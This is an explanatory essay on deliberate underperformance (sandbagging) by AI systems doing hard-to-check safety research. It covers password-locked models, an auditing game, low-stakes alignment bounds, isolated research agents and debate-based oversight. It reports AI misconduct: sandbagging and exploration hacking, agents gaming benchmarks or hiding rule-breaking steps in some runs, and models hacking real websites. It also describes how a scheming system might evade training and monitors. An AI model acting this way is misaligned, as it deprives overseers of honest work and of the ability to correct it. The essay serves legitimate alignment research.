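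Without training the models, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. They were then allowed to train on up to 16 demonstrations per task, but chose to use just one, a transcript of Claude Opus solving a problem that the model had struggled with. They trained on this transcript many times and kept the version of the model that scored highest on the test.

One demonstration restored Cedar's full performance on each task where the auditors tried it. Their estimate of the probability that Cedar was underperforming rose from 25% to 96%. The auditors ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges, but when the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

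Honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the honest model the auditors used for comparison gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. Even Oak's improvement was not all hidden ability, since the password raised its score by only 13 points. Partly because of such gains, the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

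Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. A developer who mainly wants good work does not need to know whether a model improved because it stopped holding back or because it learned something new.

But the method relied on demonstrations from a stronger model and on tests with clear answers to identify the best version of the retrained model. A developer may not have either for research. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that excellent demonstrations may be impossible to produce for open-ended research, and that training a reasoning model on another model's work could disrupt how it reasons.

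### Why a trained-in habit may be shallower

Underperformance that arose by itself might be harder to remove than the habits trained into the models in these two studies. A password-locked model only has to follow a simple rule about when to do badly, but a system with a reason to hold back could respond to retraining by looking for other opportunities to underperform.

Greenblatt and colleagues found signs that the locks were shallow. Retraining a model on the weak answers it was already imitating made it slightly more accurate on two of the four tasks. They also trained very small models to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models that learned to underperform from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had first learned to do the task well, but all of them unlocked with fairly few demonstrations.

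In a post about the paper, Roger and Greenblatt add that password-locked models don't try to control what they learn from retraining. A scheming model might have some control over how retraining affects its behaviour on other tasks, so the experiments may overstate how far the improvement spreads.

A natural disposition to underperform may also be easier to deal with. A model that has to reason about when to underperform may reveal this in its chain of thought, whereas Cedar and Oak had learned to underperform without that reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt point out that more capable models generally learn from fewer examples. For tasks as narrow as mathematics problems, they thought it likely that 100 ideal demonstrations would recover 95% of a scheming model's hidden performance. But nobody may be able to write such demonstrations for the best research.

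### Whether effort carries over

If nobody can demonstrate excellent research or recognise it reliably, developers might still train a system to make a full effort on tasks they can check. Deliberate underperformance would survive this training only if the system's skill carried over to research but its effort did not.

A small extension of the training-loop calculation shows how much has to carry over. Suppose effort depends partly on a general tendency g and partly on a tendency specific to each kind of task:

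z_checkable = g + c and z_fuzzy = g + f.

Training on checkable tasks changes g and c but not f. Let s be the share of the change in z_checkable that comes from g. Suppose the system starts out making a full effort on 10% of checkable tasks and 10% of fuzzy tasks, and training raises the rate on checkable tasks to 99%. The result on fuzzy tasks is then as follows.

| Share of the change that is general (s) | Full effort on fuzzy tasks after training |
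|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 0.9 | 98% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that effort can do a lot of good even if it carries over only partly. Underperformance remains common only if the system learns to treat checkable tasks almost entirely as a special case. Stastny and Shlegeris similarly distinguish a system's decision about whether to hold back in general from its decision about a particular type of input. They hope training will change the general decision but worry it will change only the particular one.

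Some of the effort a model learns to make on checkable tasks will probably carry over to research. Training on one example usually changes a model's behaviour on similar examples, so a model can't easily confine its good work to the exact tasks in its training data. It would also have to distinguish reliably between work that can be checked and work that can't, which is hard when a research project mixes checkable work such as debugging with judgements that nobody can check. Effort is also partly a skill, so a model that has learned to recheck its results or try a second approach when programming may do the same in research.

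Experiments offer some support for the idea that training on one kind of task can restore performance on others. When Greenblatt and colleagues retrained a password-locked model on one category of mathematics problems, its performance on the other categories recovered fully. This often worked even when each category had its own password. In the auditing game, one demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking challenges and by 41 points at tic-tac-toe.

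Oak did not respond in this way. Training it on a reasoning task raised its score on that task by 7 points but did not improve its performance on the hacking challenges, the only tasks on which it deliberately underperformed. A system that holds back only on fuzzy research would resemble Oak more than Cedar.

Training on checkable tasks could produce such a system, because it penalizes holding back only where someone can check. Taylor and colleagues raise a similar possibility: a model might do well on tasks with easily verifiable answers because it suspects those tasks are part of its training, and underperform elsewhere.

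A misaligned system might also have a reason to do safety research badly even if it worked hard at programming. Greenblatt reported in 2026 that ordinary models already seem to do sloppier work on tasks that are hard to check, though this may be carelessness or reward hacking rather than deliberate underperformance.

People also disagree about whether skill carries over. Some expect that training on enough checkable tasks will eventually make models good at fuzzy ones too, but Bowkis and colleagues are sceptical. They accept that models are good at writing, which is a fuzzy task, but attribute this to direct training on feedback about writing, which people can judge fairly reliably. If they are right, a system trained mainly on checkable tasks may do mediocre research simply because it can't do better.

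The experiments with password-locked models and the auditing game are not exhaustive, but they suggest that training can remove a habit of underperforming across many tasks and may leave in place one that is limited to certain tasks. It would be risky to assume that a system with a reason to hold back would do so across many tasks.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Another possibility is to train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and hope it learns what the task is without copying all the mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues called this weak-to-strong generalisation in a 2023 paper. The weak model stands in for people who supervise a system more capable than they are.

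Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(strong model after weak supervision − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct answers − weak supervisor).

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 75% after learning from it. If the same model would get 80% after training on correct answers, then learning from the weak supervisor recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points in the gap, or 75%.

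The password-locked models that did better than Llama 7B after being trained to imitate it are probably an example. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that reproducing all of Llama 7B's errors was too hard for the locked models, so they correctly answered some questions that Llama 7B got wrong.

Weak-to-strong generalisation is weak protection against deliberate underperformance. A strong model that copies its supervisor's mistakes fits the training data better than one that corrects them, so a model that is underperforming on purpose can learn to make the same mistakes. Stastny and Shlegeris consider it dangerous to rely on weak-to-strong generalisation if the model is scheming.

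More recent work has used AI agents to improve the training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that their agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents this as a possible way to supervise systems smarter than people.

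The agents could make progress partly because they had a number to improve, the performance gap recovered. Calculating it requires correct answers, which researchers can hide from the strong model during training and use afterwards to test it. If nobody can answer a research question reliably, the developer has no correct answers to test against and can't tell how much of the gap the method has closed.

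### Confirming that transfer worked

The same difficulty applies to any attempt to train on one task and rely on transfer to another. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A developer might train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that this also teaches it to design good experiments. But nobody can confirm that the skill transferred if nobody can judge the new experiments. And if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the system may learn to predict the results of poor tests.

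They suggest that researchers could either learn enough about generalisation to predict when it will succeed or find better ways to grade the difficult task. In the meantime, they propose experiments on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and on research questions settled after the model's training cutoff. In both cases, researchers can hold back a reliable answer and use it later to check the result.

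Experiments like these could show whether effort tends to carry over in systems that are not trying to deceive anyone, which is the case Bowkis and colleagues consider. A good result would be less reassuring with a scheming system, because the system might recognise that someone can check this piece of research, though a bad result would still be a useful warning.

### Safety research with a measurable outcome

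Some safety research is itself checkable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) similarly used an agent to reduce measured rates of unsafe behaviour.

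In the study by Chen and colleagues, five agents worked in parallel on each kind of behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score from a separate evaluator. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated

(score after training − original score) / (best possible score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean is zero if any fraction is zero, so a method couldn't score well by improving on some benchmarks and ignoring another. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

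For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method improved on the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven of the behaviours for which people proposed ideas. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the highest scorer out of about 150. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

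Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, some built training data to resemble the benchmarks, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Anthropic cautions that even the open-ended behavioural tests in the study are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that the study did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

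The scores were used to choose between methods, not to train the agents. But a developer could train on them, and would get far more grades than from ordinary research projects. An agent that held back its best methods would tend to score lower, and training could correct this. A high score alone would not rule out holding back, because an agent can beat human researchers and still be withholding a better idea.

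Such training would be most useful against a system that underperforms on safety research because the subject is safety. A system that underperforms wherever nobody can check its work could still do its best on these benchmarks and hold back when deciding which dangers to study or whether a benchmark measures the right thing. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people rather than an AI chose the ten behaviours.

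## When research counts as low-stakes, and what that leaves unsolved

If training on grades and demonstrations leaves some deliberate underperformance, the damage depends on how much each piece of research matters. A developer can tolerate a poor idea if there is time to notice it and retrain the system before poor ideas add up to serious harm. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) makes this intuition precise.

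### Christiano's low-stakes setting

A situation is low-stakes, in Christiano's sense, if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Among other things, this means that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.

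When research is low-stakes, meaning that no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, developers can rely on online training, which continues during deployment on the tasks that arise there. A system that did well on its training tasks may still fail on unfamiliar ones, but with online training developers don't have to anticipate those tasks. They can let the system do badly on a new kind of task for a while and retrain it on the results, because its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

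Online training also makes it harder for a system to work well during training and slack off once deployed. If training never stops, slacking off always risks a lower grade, provided the grader can recognise it.

The low-stakes condition is about the system's surroundings, not its motives. This makes it useful for thinking about deliberate underperformance, because a developer can limit the effect of any one decision without knowing whether the system is really trying.

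Let r be the most that one decision can cost, k the delay before retraining (counted in decisions) and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's target is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than

O(r k √T),

where the O means "up to a constant factor".

The argument for this target begins by splitting the total loss into losses from individual decisions. Christiano measures each decision's loss by how much it lowers the utility people could still expect if the system behaved perfectly from then on. Suppose an aligned system would achieve 100. If the first decision loses 2, the best achievable total falls to 98. If the second loses nothing and the third loses 1, the system ends on 97. The shortfall of 3 is the sum of the individual losses, so training that reduces the loss from each decision also reduces the total.

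Gradient descent keeps this sum within the target if the losses are convex. A convex loss is shaped like a single valley, so going downhill always leads towards the bottom. The losses of neural networks are not convex, and nobody has proved the bound for language models.

Christiano gives two reasons to expect something similar anyway. First, gradient descent's failures to find the best model should hurt aligned and misaligned models alike. Second, anyone who proposes a way to align AI already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one, and that explanation would supply most of what the bound requires. Neither reason fully covers exploration hacking, because a misaligned model could use it to make full effort harder for training to find, while an aligned model would not.

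The argument also assumes that the training objective is the real utility of each decision. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can calculate this, since the best decision may depend on facts that people learn only years later. He therefore settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation.

### Losses that the grader misses

The table shows the bound for r = 1 and k = 10, with the constant factor dropped. The last column is not part of Christiano's result. It illustrates the case where the grader overlooks a loss of 0.3 on every decision.

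| Number of decisions | Most they could cost together | Shortfall allowed by the bound | Loss the grader overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 |

After 100 decisions the bound is uninformative, because it is no lower than the maximum possible loss. It becomes useful only when the number of decisions, T, is larger than k². After 10,000 decisions it limits the loss to a tenth of the maximum, and after a million to a hundredth.

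The grades don't reflect the overlooked loss, so it does not shrink in this way. It stays at 30% of what was at stake however long training continues, and after about 1,100 decisions it exceeds the shortfall the bound allows.

Buhl and colleagues apply Christiano's setting to a research agent and include a similar term in their bound, O(r k √T + r e T), where e is the fraction of decisions the system still gets wrong after successful training. If e is 1%, the second term is 100 after 10,000 decisions, a tenth of the first, and equals it only after a million. A small blind spot may therefore be tolerable for a long time, but a weak grader of research could have a large one.

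A low-stakes setting therefore gives time to correct only what the grader can see. Christiano makes a similar point by imagining a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous harm there, because things could get worse through a thousand small steps that nobody understood. A commenter on the post made a related point about unfamiliar tasks. The system no longer has to handle them unaided, but the training signal still has to be accurate on them, so somebody has to grade the new work correctly.

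A later reviewer of the post was more optimistic and thought that existing techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on low-stakes alignment, and had therefore mostly solved the problem of finding a good objective. That may be right for tasks that people judge well, but it is harder to believe for research, given how often the NeurIPS committees disagreed and how poorly early scores predicted project outcomes in the study by Si and colleagues.

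The delay k is also a problem in research. Suppose a company's agents choose 100 research directions a year, and it takes three years to learn whether a choice was good. The agents then make about 300 more choices before training can use the result of the first, so k is about 300. With k = 300, the bound is uninformative until they have made 90,000 choices, although training might do much better than the bound. The company could instead grade each choice immediately, but it would then be training on early opinions and any systematic errors in them.

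### An isolated research agent

In a risk document from April 2026, Anthropic lists diffuse sandbagging on safety research separately from targeted undermining of it. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August edition keeps both among its eight pathways to catastrophe. Diffuse sandbagging spreads small losses over a lot of work, whereas targeted undermining spoils a result that matters. A low-stakes setting protects against targeted undermining because no single result matters very much, but diffuse sandbagging can continue for as long as the grader overlooks the losses.

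Much everyday research looks low-stakes because researchers try many ideas that fail, and a bad one may waste a few days. But they have to recognise a bad idea before they can discard it. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* placed alignment research somewhere between mathematics, where recognising good work is much easier than producing it, and fields that rest on complicated judgements, where it is not much easier.

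Buhl and colleagues describe a hypothetical deployment they think would be low-stakes. An AI company uses one copy of a system to give advice and keeps a second copy in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send the second copy a research question, such as how to improve a method for making a model unlearn something. That copy works for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

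Several features limit the damage. Unless the agent escapes, it can affect the world only through what leaves the datacentre. The reset limits how far it can build on earlier bad actions, and online training restricts it to bad actions the graders miss. The questions exclude value judgements, because people are less likely to be systematically biased about technical matters. Buhl and colleagues also assume that the system is not extremely superhuman.

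They then argue that sabotaging the research effectively would take at least Z bad actions, and that the agent makes too few errors to reach Z in one run. Suppose a run consists of 200 actions, 1% of actions are bad, and sabotage needs ten bad actions. A run then contains two bad actions on average, and if errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 25,000. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because a system that chose when to misbehave could behave well in most runs and concentrate its bad actions in a few.

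The argument is weaker for deliberate underperformance, because a model can pass over its best idea in a single decision, without making a false statement. Buhl and colleagues propose grading each action on whether it is the right next step, which would catch the omission if the grader knew of the better step. They also propose checking every finished paper several times and using it only if it passes each time. A flaw that each check catches half the time would get through five independent checks about 3% of the time. But a mediocre paper would pass all five if no checker could see that a better one was possible.

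Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may miss misleading emphasis and errors that are harmless individually but harmful together. They also list subtle sabotage over long periods as a way the argument could fail. Resetting the datacentre reduces this risk by making it harder for runs to coordinate. But steady underperformance needs no coordination, because the tendency to hold back is stored in the model's weights. A reset erases the agent's files but leaves the weights unchanged, so every new run starts with the same tendency.

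The isolation may also be imperfect, so a developer who relies on it to class research as low-stakes needs to be sure that it works. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in an evaluation. On three of those occasions they hacked real websites, and the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

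The most encouraging possibility Buhl and colleagues raise is that people may make fewer grading errors when the consequences are severe. The errors that remain after training would then mostly be minor. This seems plausible for false results, since people check more carefully when a lot depends on the answer. But extra care is less likely to reveal a better idea that only the system has thought of.

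### When many small results support one large decision

Some research results influence decisions that a company cannot easily reverse, such as whether to deploy a new system. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues consider, each generation of AI agents helps researchers study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the agent.

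In most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Here an overconfident assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone finds the mistake, and retraining might come too late.

Even one such decision makes Christiano's bound useless, because r is the largest loss that any single decision can cause. Suppose 9,999 decisions can each cause a loss of 1, while a single deployment decision can cause a loss of 5,000. The total loss can't exceed about 15,000, but r is now 5,000, and with k = 10 the bound allows a shortfall of 5 million. A developer could handle deployment separately, under stricter rules, and treat the other 9,999 decisions as low-stakes. But the deployment decision depends on research that those 9,999 decisions produced.

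Bowkis and colleagues illustrate this with ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how agents come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers fail, even if every experiment in them was sound.

Suppose the developers start out thinking that the agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the results are independent, together they multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

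Now suppose that, even with the results in hand, there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing about scheming. The probability of scheming is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%,

or about fifty times the figure that the developers would reach by treating the papers as independent. Ten more papers based on the same theory would barely help, because the probability can't fall below 5% unless somebody tests the theory. Diversity helps more than volume. If five of the original papers relied on one theory and five on another, each with its own 10% chance of being wrong, the probability of scheming would be about 1.1%.

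The developers could make this correction if they knew about the shared assumption, but Bowkis and colleagues expect many such connections to go unnoticed. Copies of an agent share weights and training data, and agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers also share biases, and research groups borrow one another's methods. Comparing papers two at a time can miss some connections. If two results are independent coin tosses and a third records whether they match, any two of the three look unrelated, yet together they determine the third.

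The connections can also change suddenly. Many papers might assume that models cannot yet manipulate their own training. If the next agent learns to do so, the conclusions of all those papers become doubtful at once.

Reading fewer papers would simplify the problem, but if an agent selects them, the developers depend on its judgement of what matters. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, which show how uncertain claims depend on one another and are used in safety-critical engineering. They also propose that an agent could replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its findings. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the score. People would have less to check, but a high score would show only that the new studies preserved the original conclusions,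 including any mistaken ones.

All this could happen even with agents that do their best. An agent that holds back could make it worse without writing anything false. In the example, the most valuable eleventh paper would test the shared theory, but a grader might score a routine experiment just as highly, so the agent could keep proposing routine experiments. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research, including judging whether it is broad enough, among the tasks people find hardest to supervise.

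### Research that is always somewhat worse than it could be

Even if no single result is decisive and no shared assumption turns out to be wrong, steady underperformance would slow safety research. That could be serious if the research has to finish before someone builds a more dangerous system.

For example, suppose a safety problem needs 24 months of research at full effort, and the system that makes the problem urgent will arrive in 28 months. A research system working at three-quarters of its ability would need 32 months. It would lose only about a week of progress each month, which nobody would regard as a disaster, but the solution would arrive four months late.

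The example also shows how a series of apparently low-stakes decisions can stop being low-stakes. During the first 16 months, the system could still meet the deadline by switching to full effort. After that, the four spare months are gone, and one more month of holding back makes the solution late. In practice, nobody knows the exact deadline, so each lost week slightly raises the chance of being late.

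Research on making AI more capable is less vulnerable to this kind of loss because its results are easier to measure. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Training on those results would tend to correct a system that held back. If safety research has no equally reliable measure, capabilities could advance at close to full speed while safety research lags behind. This could happen even if the system didn't single out safety research but held back wherever nobody could tell.

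Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that its models would probably get caught over time if they consciously sandbagged. He is less confident about sandbagging that comes from a lack of motivation, which he thinks clearly exists to some extent. Some of that is carelessness rather than deliberate underperformance by the definitions used here, but the research is lost in both cases. He doubts the effects are currently large enough to be a serious problem on their own, though he thinks Anthropic is overconfident in arguing this.

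He also notes that one of Anthropic's main risk estimates, the expected harm from known misalignment, leaves out opportunity cost, meaning what people could achieve if models were much better aligned. Leaving it out is reasonable in an estimate of catastrophic harm, since a missed opportunity usually isn't a catastrophe. But most of the loss from mediocre safety research is missed opportunity, so the estimate can be low and accurate even when the research falls well short of what the system could do.

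When losses build up slowly, there is no obvious moment of failure. People working with a system that produces better research than they do may reasonably be pleased with it, and they have no full-effort version to compare it with. They may also be right to keep using it, since mediocre research can be much better than none. The danger is that the developers treat its output as the best available and plan around it. If a capable system works on a safety problem for a year without much progress, they might conclude that the problem is very hard, and either give up on it or deploy without a solution.

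## Whether scalable oversight can supply better grades

Scalable oversight might help graders tell mediocre research from the best available. It is a family of methods that help judges grade work they could not grade reliably unaided, usually by having AI systems do some of the checking. The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two models argue about an answer, a person or a weaker model judges the argument, and the verdict becomes the training reward.

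### A debate about one report

Suppose a developer asks a system whether a certain method makes language models forget hazardous knowledge. The system applies the method to three models, tests them on multiple-choice questions and finds that their scores have dropped to chance. It concludes in its report that the method works. This research is plausible but mediocre, and a grader who reads only the report gives it a 7, the same grade an excellent report would get.

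In a debate, a second copy of the system attacks the report and the first copy defends it.

1. The critic objects that low scores don't show that the knowledge is gone, because a little retraining might bring it back.
2. The defender points to an appendix, which describes a retraining test after which the scores stayed low.
3. The critic replies that this retraining was too weak to teach the models anything.
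4. The defender insists that it was strong enough.
5. The judge opens the training log, sees that the models barely improved even on the retraining examples, and rules for the critic.

The judge has to read one graph and doesn't need to know how to test a model for forgetting. The critic gets a reward of 1 and the defender gets 0, so training makes reports with such a weak test less likely. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from programming, where an argument about a long piece of code depends on which version of a library is in use.

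Suppose the judge in a debate upholds an objection to a mediocre report with probability u and an objection to an excellent report with probability v. If an upheld objection lowers a report's score by one point, excellent reports that previously tied with mediocre ones now score u − v points higher on average. With u = 0.7 and v = 0.2, the gap is 0.5 points. In the earlier example, where the system starts out writing 59 mediocre reports for every excellent one and b is 0.1, that gap raises the share of excellent reports after training from 1.7% to 72%.

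This works as long as objections to mediocre work succeed more often than objections to excellent work, even if the judge can't recognise excellence. If the critic can make both look equally bad, u equals v and the two are tied again.

### Critique and decomposition

Critique is a shorter version of debate in which a critic writes one assessment of the report and the judge reads both. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing the rebuttals from a debate made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. The paper also cites earlier work in which critiques by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

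Decomposition divides a question that is too hard to judge into easier ones. To decide whether a research direction is promising, a developer might ask what the first experiment would cost, whether anyone has tried it before, and what each possible result would imply. People or models answer these questions separately, and someone combines the answers. This can require many answers, because each part may need dividing again. Debate takes less work because the judge rules only on the part the two sides end up arguing about.

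### From better grades to an honest researcher

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show, beyond better verdicts, before relying on debate to train a research agent. Their argument has four main claims, and they say it is not very strong with current techniques.

The first claim is that training brings the two debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could raise its average reward much by switching to any other policy. A mathematical proof could show that capable enough debaters exist, and rewards levelling off would suggest that training had settled. But rewards also level off when a system never tries its best arguments. The developer therefore needs evidence that the system isn't passing up large rewards from behaviour it hasn't tried, which Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee.

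Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to check whether training has come close to the best play. A developer could freeze the defender, train the critic further and see whether the defender's reward falls. If it doesn't fall much, the defender probably had no important weakness that better play would have fixed. However, the reward would also hold steady if the critic was holding back. A developer could also take many samples from a trusted model and keep the best, which gives a minimum for what training should be able to find. None of these methods is robust yet, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap. They also admit that their view of exploration hacking as the main obstacle to reaching the best play is mostly a hunch.

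Even a perfect exploration guarantee would apply only to reward, so a system could pass the test and still hold back wherever debate gives excellent and mediocre work the same score.

The next claim is that the best play in a debate gives mostly correct answers. Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate that follows every argument and counterargument to its end and asks a judge about each one. It would be far too long to run, but they assume that it would usually reach the truth. A real debate follows a single line of argument as a shortcut to the same answer, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening moves were good.

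The shortcut works only if neither side can win with a false argument that its opponent can't refute. The judges must also be free of large systematic errors. Since people can't judge every debate in a training run, a model would imitate their judgement, so this condition applies to both the people's errors and the model's. A developer could check judges against known answers in mathematics, but judges who do well there may not do well on research. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

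They also point out that a debater could change the meaning of a word between subclaims. A report might call a method "robust" in one place because it survives rephrased questions and in another because it supposedly survives retraining. A judge who rules on only one subclaim would not notice the switch.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) shows why the assumption about judges matters. In its experiment, 119 of 188 judges (63%) sided with the debater whose case involved a cognitive bias. Only 2 of the 8 judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with that debater, which is encouraging, but eight judges are far too few to establish much. Judges whose explanations alluded to the bias sided with that debater about as often as the others did, so being generally aware of bias may not protect judges much.

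The third claim is that continued training keeps the system honest during deployment. Buhl and colleagues consider this fairly straightforward if the developer updates the system often enough. But continued training uses the same judges, so it also preserves their systematic mistakes. The last claim is that the remaining errors are tolerable, which requires a low-stakes setting. If the system steadily underperforms, this claim holds only while the accumulated losses stay small.

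### Arguments that nobody can refute

In the simplest form of recursive debate, the critic picks one of the defender's subclaims to challenge. A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false one. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that this number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that this is false for at least one range but can't tell which. Whichever range it challenges, the dishonest debater divides that range again, and the honest debater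 never finds the flaw.

Something similar could happen with a research report that depends on 500 decisions about cleaning the data. A failed replication might convince both debaters that one of the decisions was wrong, but finding out which one could take months.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw. The prover divides its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it gains a reward equal to the size of the error; otherwise, it loses that amount.

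Take ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and assume that neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% probability. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average reward is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The obfuscated argument therefore gets no reward. The estimator can also reject the overall claim, because its probabilities reflect that the ten subclaims are not all true. This is a simplified version of the protocol. In the full version, most rewards depend on inconsistencies between the estimator's successive probabilities, and human judgement is used only in the last round.

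Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low without using much more computation than the prover, but only if the prover divides each claim into a small number of parts. The required computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts, so the factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only with a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, so reversing the majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. Overturning a random quarter gives each favourable study a 1/4 chance of being wrong and is certain to change the majority, so ρ is 4. A chain of ten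 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10.

The honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of division. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 if ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ = 10. The actual rewards might be much larger, but it could take many debates to distinguish rewards near the minimum from random error.

An honest prover with an unstable argument may lose even if its conclusion is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is the better mistake to make, since people should distrust conclusions that depend on many uncertain steps being exactly right. But in research, training might steer a system away from excellent work that needs a long chain of reasoning.

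An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects. The corrected theorem covers yes-or-no questions with idealised debaters, so it can't show by itself that debate will produce useful grades for research.

### What recent experiments have found

Recent experiments give debate some support, but they use factual claims, mathematics, programming and puzzles, and none of them has judges grade research projects.

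The study closest to research tasks is Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In their experiments, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether weaker models could tell if a stronger model had solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the stronger model defends its answer with no critic. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained a model on a weaker model's verdicts. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved mathematics problems, the same model wrote critiques, and the weaker Gemini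 2.5 Flash Lite judged them.

| Study | Measure | Compared with | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Human judges' accuracy | The same judges before the debate | 41.3% to 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge | The same model before the debate | 84.9% to 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as judge | The same model before the debate | 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance |
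| Elasky and colleagues | Judges' macro-F1, which weights right and wrong answers equally | Consultancy | Up 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, no clear change for two |
| Kenton and colleagues | Trained model's best accuracy | Training with the same judge and no critic | 72.6% to 74.7% |

The human judges were right 57.6% of the time, which is not much better than guessing between two claims. But Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic, so the gain shows that debate can correct misconceptions. Consultancy did not help these judges.

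Even a judge this unreliable could be useful for training. If a judge passed 57.6% of excellent reports and 42.4% of mediocre ones, and each pass earned one point, excellent reports would score about 0.15 points higher on average. With starting odds of 59 to 1 against excellent reports, that advantage would raise their share to only 7% when b is 0.1, but to 97% when b is 0.02. This assumes that the judge's errors are random, that there are enough grades to reveal the difference, and that debate helps as much with research as with factual claims.

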